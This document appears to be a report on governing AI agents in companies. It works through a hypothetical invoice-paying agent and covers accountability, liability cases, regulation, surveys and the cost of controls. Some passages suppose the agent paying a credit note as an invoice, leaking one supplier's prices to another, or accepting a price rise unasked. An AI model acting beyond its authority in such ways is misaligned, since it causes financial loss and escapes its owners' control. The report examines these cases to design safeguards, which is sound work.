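Next, the investigators look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole. The clerks knew that many credit notes arrive every January, but no engineer had asked them. The company learned of wrong payments only from suppliers, months late. Finally, the investigators recommend changes and assign someone to check that they work. Here, the payment program should block a second payment for the same order, the test set should include credit notes, and a clerk should compare the company's records with suppliers' statements every month.

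Restoring the missing sentence would not have stopped the payment program from paying twice for an order the next time something confused the agent. In a quicker inquiry, investigators might have concluded that the model misread a credit note, made only that fix and closed the case.

CAST needs some adaptation for the agent itself. Investigators can ask the engineer why she removed the sentence, but the model's answer to a similar question would be unreliable. Instead, they can use the release record to test the December and November versions on the same credit note 50 times each, with payments switched off. If the December version tries to pay it 40 times and the November version twice, removing the sentence made the error far more likely, but restoring it would not fully prevent the error.

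## Who is accountable, and what do regulators and enterprises do?

The company that runs an agent is usually accountable to outsiders for what the agent does, even if another company built it. Inside the company, one business owner should be accountable for the results and have the authority to restrict the agent or switch it off. Financial supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to agents instead of writing new ones, and few binding rules written for AI would apply to an agent that pays a manufacturer's invoices. Surveys measure how widely companies use agents, but not whether governance reduces incidents or raises profits.

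### Responsibility inside the company

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite a useful test from two other legal scholars, Fraser and Suzor. Accountability is coherent only if the person responsible has both knowledge of the risk and the ability to control it. The invoice company could apply this test to each role:

| Role | Answers for | Needs the power to |
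|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts payable, as business owner | The agent's purpose, its results and enough clerks to review its work | Reduce the agent's authority or switch it off |
| Engineering | Tests, release records and rollback | Hold back an untested change |
| Security | The agent's identity and credentials, and the response to attacks | Revoke credentials at any hour |
| Risk | Challenge to the criticality tiers and limits | Take a disagreement to a senior executive |
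| Internal audit | An independent check that the controls work | Read the logs, run its own tests and report to the board |
| Board | The amount of loss the company will accept | Get figures from someone other than the business owner |
| Supplier | Whatever the law and the contract assign to it | Not applicable, since the customer must secure its own rights |

Risk staff and auditors need to stay separate. If the auditors helped choose the payment limit, they would later be checking their own work. The business owner shouldn't be a committee, because each member could reasonably assume somebody else was watching the agent.

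The head of accounts payable would be responsible for recovering the money when the agent paid a credit note as an invoice, and for preventing a repeat. The error wouldn't be hers alone, because an engineer had removed the relevant instruction and the payment program lacked a check. But without an owner, each person could fix one part, and nobody might ask whether the agent should keep its authority in the meantime.

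### Agents inside other products

This division of work assumes that the company knows it has an agent. Suppose its accounting software gains an agent in a routine update. The agent emails suppliers about missing purchase orders and runs on a third company's model. Nobody at the company bought an agent, so nobody held a design review or named an owner. Security staff see only the accounting software's usual login. If the agent sends one supplier another supplier's prices, the company's engineers can't read its logs.

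Reed and colleagues describe the supply chain behind such a product. The developer of the model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The software company that adapts the model may be smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The customer knows its own business but may not know about faults that others found earlier. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so nobody may have known about them.

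The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) leaves responsibility with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the FCA's examples of good practice also cover AI embedded in another system. Keeping responsibility with the firm is a simple rule that lets harmed customers know whom to complain to and gives firms a reason to refuse products they don't understand.

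Reed and colleagues object that putting the full burden on one party makes it liable for things it does not know about or control. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but add duties for developers and integrators, based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, but there is little reason to suspect that the funding shaped the proposal, which would add duties for companies like Microsoft.

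Evidence from British finance supports the objection. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems well, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times report. The AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) show that members of a Bank of England advisory group also discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' changes, which often come at short notice.

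A contract can close part of the gap. The invoice company should ask for these terms:

- New agent functions stay off until the customer switches them on.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model.
- The agent has its own identity, and the customer can read its logs.
- The supplier reports incidents and helps to investigate them.
- The contract states who pays for which errors.

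A small customer may not get these terms from a large software company, but it can still limit what the product can reach. Even without those terms, if the accounting software can only read supplier records and has no route to the payment program, an unexpected agent can't make a payment.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's liability for automated advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt paid full price, applied for the reduction and was refused.

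Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision carries less legal weight than its fame suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind the courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The chatbot also only gave advice, which Moffatt then acted on. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so liability wasn't automatic. A company with good test records might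 have had a better defence, although it would still have had to explain why it gave a customer wrong information.

An agent can also commit a company to a deal. If the invoice agent emailed a supplier to accept a 10% price rise, the dispute would be about whether a contract existed. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. A supplier that bargained with the agent in good faith could therefore hold the company to the price. But a model law has no force until a country adopts it.

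In a later US ruling, *Mobley v. Workday* (July 2024), a federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The judge accepted that a supplier could legally count as an employer's "agent" if the employer had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. The court didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated, and the software was not an AI agent as this field uses the term. But the ruling suggests that a supplier can share liability when its product makes decisions for the customer, which would matter more as products act with less human involvement.

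### Binding law in the European Union

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and some work in critical infrastructure. It calls the developer of a system the "provider" and the company that uses it the "deployer". Deployers of high-risk systems must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
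- make sure that the input data they control are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs they control for at least six months
- tell workers before using such a system in the workplace

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

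Paying invoices is not on the high-risk list, but an agent built for general office work can easily take on other tasks. If a manager asks it to rank job applicants, the use may become high-risk, and a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can take on the provider's heavier duties. Few managers would expect a chat request to have that effect, so software should block such tasks or at least refer them to someone who knows the rules.

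Banks, insurers and investment firms in the EU have also had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. It has no special rules for agents but covers the software and online services that financial firms depend on. A firm's management body bears ultimate responsibility for the risks from this technology. The firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, report major incidents, test its systems and plan how to stop using the suppliers that support its critical functions. European supervisors can directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. This partly provides the shared responsibility that Reed and colleagues want, although a developer whose model reaches a bank only through another company's product may not be among those suppliers.

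### What financial supervisors say about agents

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, considers its rules technologically neutral and applies them to AI as it does to any other tool. A page on agents in FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) warns that they may act without human approval, exceed the user's authority, mishandle sensitive data or pursue a badly designed goal, and that long chains of reasoning may be hard to audit. Firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve people, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. This wording creates no new duty, but an existing rule requires firms to have a reasonably designed system of supervision. A broker that let an agent trade without one could break that rule even though the rule doesn't mention AI.

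US banks received less direction in April 2026, when three federal regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, most of which dated from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the guidance. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank used an agent like the invoice company's, the guidance would cover neither the language model nor the payment limits around it.

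Regulators still expect banks to govern agents despite the exclusion. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable even for the tools it covers. The regulators also said they would ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners that does cover agents. It has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework addresses agents operated by vendors, changes to AI functions and contractual responsibility for errors. It creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it.

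In practice, banks can't easily ignore a document that examiners use to prepare their questions. By June, examiners were asking about kill switches and vendors, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that they were also asking about limits on agents, approvals, audit trails and ways to shut agents down. A bank that couldn't answer would have trouble showing that it managed its risks, whatever the framework's status.

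The FCA has been more direct. In guidance of 24 November 2026, it told firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what the risks are, and what controls are needed "in real time and in stress situations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand these risks. The FCA can fine firms that break existing rules and ban individuals from regulated work. It also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by a customer's agent. The invoice company's bank might therefore ask for proof that a person authorised the agent.

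Supervisors and firms disagree less about this approach than one might expect. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants in the Bank's three discussions with regulated firms in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. General rules don't go out of date with each new model, and the firms had an interest in avoiding more detailed ones. But general rules also create uncertainty, because each firm has to work out what "reasonable" supervision of an agent means. Some members of the AI Consortium thought certain high-risk uses might need specific controls, such as circuit breakers that stop a system at a predefined point.

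### Voluntary frameworks and standards

Singapore's IMDA published its framework for agents in January 2026. Companies can follow all or part of it, and it creates no legal duties of its own. It has four dimensions:

- Assess and bound the risks upfront, by choosing suitable tasks and limiting the agent's tools and data.
- Make people meaningfully accountable, by assigning responsibilities inside and outside the company and placing approvals where they matter.
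- Implement technical controls and processes, from tests before release to monitoring afterwards.
- Enable end users to act responsibly, by telling them what the agent can do and training them to work with it.

The last dimension is easy to neglect when an agent works in the background. The invoice company's clerks need to know which checks the agent performs and which it leaves to them. It would also make sense to tell suppliers, even though they are not the agent's users, when an email comes from an agent and how to reach a clerk.

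ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. A company needs a policy, assigned roles, assessments of risks and impacts, control over suppliers, internal audits and a process for improvement. An accredited body can certify that the company's management system meets the standard, but this doesn't certify any particular agent as safe. A company could pass with a daily limit of €200,000 on an agent's payments if it had assessed and documented the risk properly. A customer choosing a supplier still has to ask its own questions, though the certificate is a reason to expect organised answers.

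In the United States, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, supports industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The identity work is the most relevant to policy controls. NIST is also preparing control overlays, which select and adapt controls from its security catalogue for a particular kind of system. In August 2025 it proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The first outline it released for discussion, in January 2026, was for predictive AI. A company that wants to require an agent overlay in a contract should check that the text it cites is final.

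For the invoice agent of a manufacturer in the EU, these documents have very different force:

| Document | Force | Application to the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, with fines, from December 2027 | None, unless someone gives the agent a high-risk task |
| DORA | Law for financial firms | None |
| FINRA and FCA rules | Binding on the firms they supervise | None directly |
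| US model-risk guidance of April 2026 | Not enforceable | None, and none at a US bank either |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | Guide for examiners | None outside the banks that the OCC supervises |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | As much as the company adopts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Covers how the company manages the agent |
| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Source of controls to copy |

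General law still applies to this agent, including contract law, data protection and the rules on keeping accounts. But it may be a long time before a regulator tells manufacturers how to govern an invoice agent.

### What companies report

The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) covers 196 firms, 86% of which used AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommended actions that people then decided on and carried out. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

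Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed results rest on 105 full responses and describe only the participating firms. If all 105 answered the question about autonomy, 2% is about two firms. The regulators had no product to sell, which makes their survey more trustworthy than most. But a firm may hesitate to tell its supervisor that its agents act autonomously, so the true share could be higher.

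A June survey report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, seems to contradict these results. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Much of the difference probably comes from how the surveys define autonomy. An agent that can put invoices on hold by itself but can't pay them has some autonomy, but not broad autonomy. If a survey counts limited and broad autonomy together, companies can't use it to judge how much authority their competitors give their agents.

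Surveys of agent governance measure different things. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise*, and 21% claimed mature governance of agents. In a survey of 206 organisations by R Systems and Everest Group, 7% had policies specific to agents. A company might govern agents well under its general software rules without a separate policy, or have a long policy that no software enforces.

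Self-ratings of "mature" are also hard to interpret, because one manager might mean that the company has written a policy and another that it tested its stop procedure last month. On the CAGE-1 scale for design reviews, a control that exists only on paper scores 2 out of 4. Executives who approved a policy may also learn late that clerks ignore it. These errors would tend to make governance look better than it is.

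Sponsors have the opposite incentive. Deloitte, which sells governance advice, and R Systems can both benefit from a finding that most companies are unprepared. That doesn't make the figures false, but a sponsor chooses the questions and the headline result. The two biases don't reliably cancel out, so 21% is not a sound estimate of how many companies control their agents well.

Survey designers could ask companies for facts that an auditor can check, such as how many agents are in the company's register, how many of them have a named owner, when someone last stopped an agent in a drill, and how long that took. Trying to answer would also show a company what it isn't tracking or testing.

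McKinsey, another consultancy that sells advice on AI, published *The state of AI in 2026* in August. Among companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating profit remained at 37%. Companies can therefore spread agents widely without seeing an effect on profit, though the agents may still pay for themselves if the benefits arrive later or are too small to see in a company's total profit.

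### What the controls cost

Hardly any company publishes the cost of controlling its agents, but the invoice company can make a rough estimate. By hand, 500 invoices a day at four minutes each would take about 8,300 hours in a year of 250 working days. The controls would take back some of that time:

| Control | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|
| Approvals, second opinions, planted errors and audits, at 140 minutes a day | 583 |
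| One day a month of processing by hand | 400 |
| Design review and hazard analysis | 84 |
| Building payment rules, logs and a stop procedure | 400 |
| Total | 1,467 |

The last two rows are guesses, and the table leaves out software licences and the cost of the agent. At €40 an hour, the controls would cost about €59,000, or 18% of the €333,000 the company would otherwise spend on clerks. The €59,000 is slightly more than the €50,000 the agent could lose in one bad day at its limit.

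The result depends on invoice volume. A company with 20 invoices a day would save at most 333 hours a year, less than the 484 hours in the last two rows. It would do better to let an agent prepare payments for a clerk to approve, buy a product with the limits built in, or not use an agent at all.

Insurance may not cover losses that the controls fail to prevent. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, according to which US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and standard policies leave significant gaps. There can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021, so the percentage makes the growth look more alarming than it is. But the invoice company should still ask its insurer whether a policy against theft would cover a payment its own software made by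 mistake.

### Delay and cancelled projects

Strict governance can delay useful work. Participants in the Bank of England's discussions said cautious risk departments may hold up AI projects, partly because those departments lack staff who understand the technology. The participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. Several thought the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs produce its outputs, could not continue as agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked how its examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experimentation, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

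Delay is expensive even at the invoice company. If a committee takes three months to approve the agent, clerks spend about 2,100 hours processing invoices that the agent could have handled. At €40 an hour, that is about €83,000, more than all the controls in the table cost, so a faster review would be worth paying for. During the review, the agent could run in the proposals-only stage and produce evidence that the committee needs anyway.

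The opposing argument is that weak governance also wastes money, because companies abandon projects they can't control. People often support this argument with a June 2025 prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. This is only a forecast, and Gartner attributed the expected cancellations to rising costs and unclear business value as well as inadequate risk controls. Good governance would not justify keeping an agent that saves nobody any time.

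The FCA's findings are better evidence, although they are examples rather than a count. Some firms had deployed AI tools before they settled who was in charge. They had no clear route for raising risks when they appeared, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). For example, if an agent had shared a clerk's login, giving it a new identity would not separate its past payments from the clerk's.

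Both arguments can be right, but about different controls. A separate identity, a payment limit and a named owner take days to arrange before release and are difficult to add later. A long questionnaire for an agent that only sorts mail takes weeks and prevents little, so a company that wants to move faster should cut the questionnaire.

None of the surveys described here links particular controls to fewer incidents or better returns. Even if one found fewer incidents at companies with strong governance, the controls might not be the reason, because well-run companies tend to have good engineers and careful staff too. Companies with better monitoring could also report more incidents because they notice more of them.

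A large company could run a better test on itself. Suppose it has 40 agents that pay invoices in different subsidiaries and plans to introduce cumulative payment limits. It could choose 20 at random to get the limits six months before the others, then compare losses, near misses and delayed payments between the two groups. Losses above the limits might be too rare to compare, but the company would quickly learn how many valid payments the limits delay.

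Regulators could collect evidence across companies. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If firms also reported how many agents they run, what authority those agents have and which controls they are under, the FCA could calculate and compare incident rates, which nobody outside these firms can do now.
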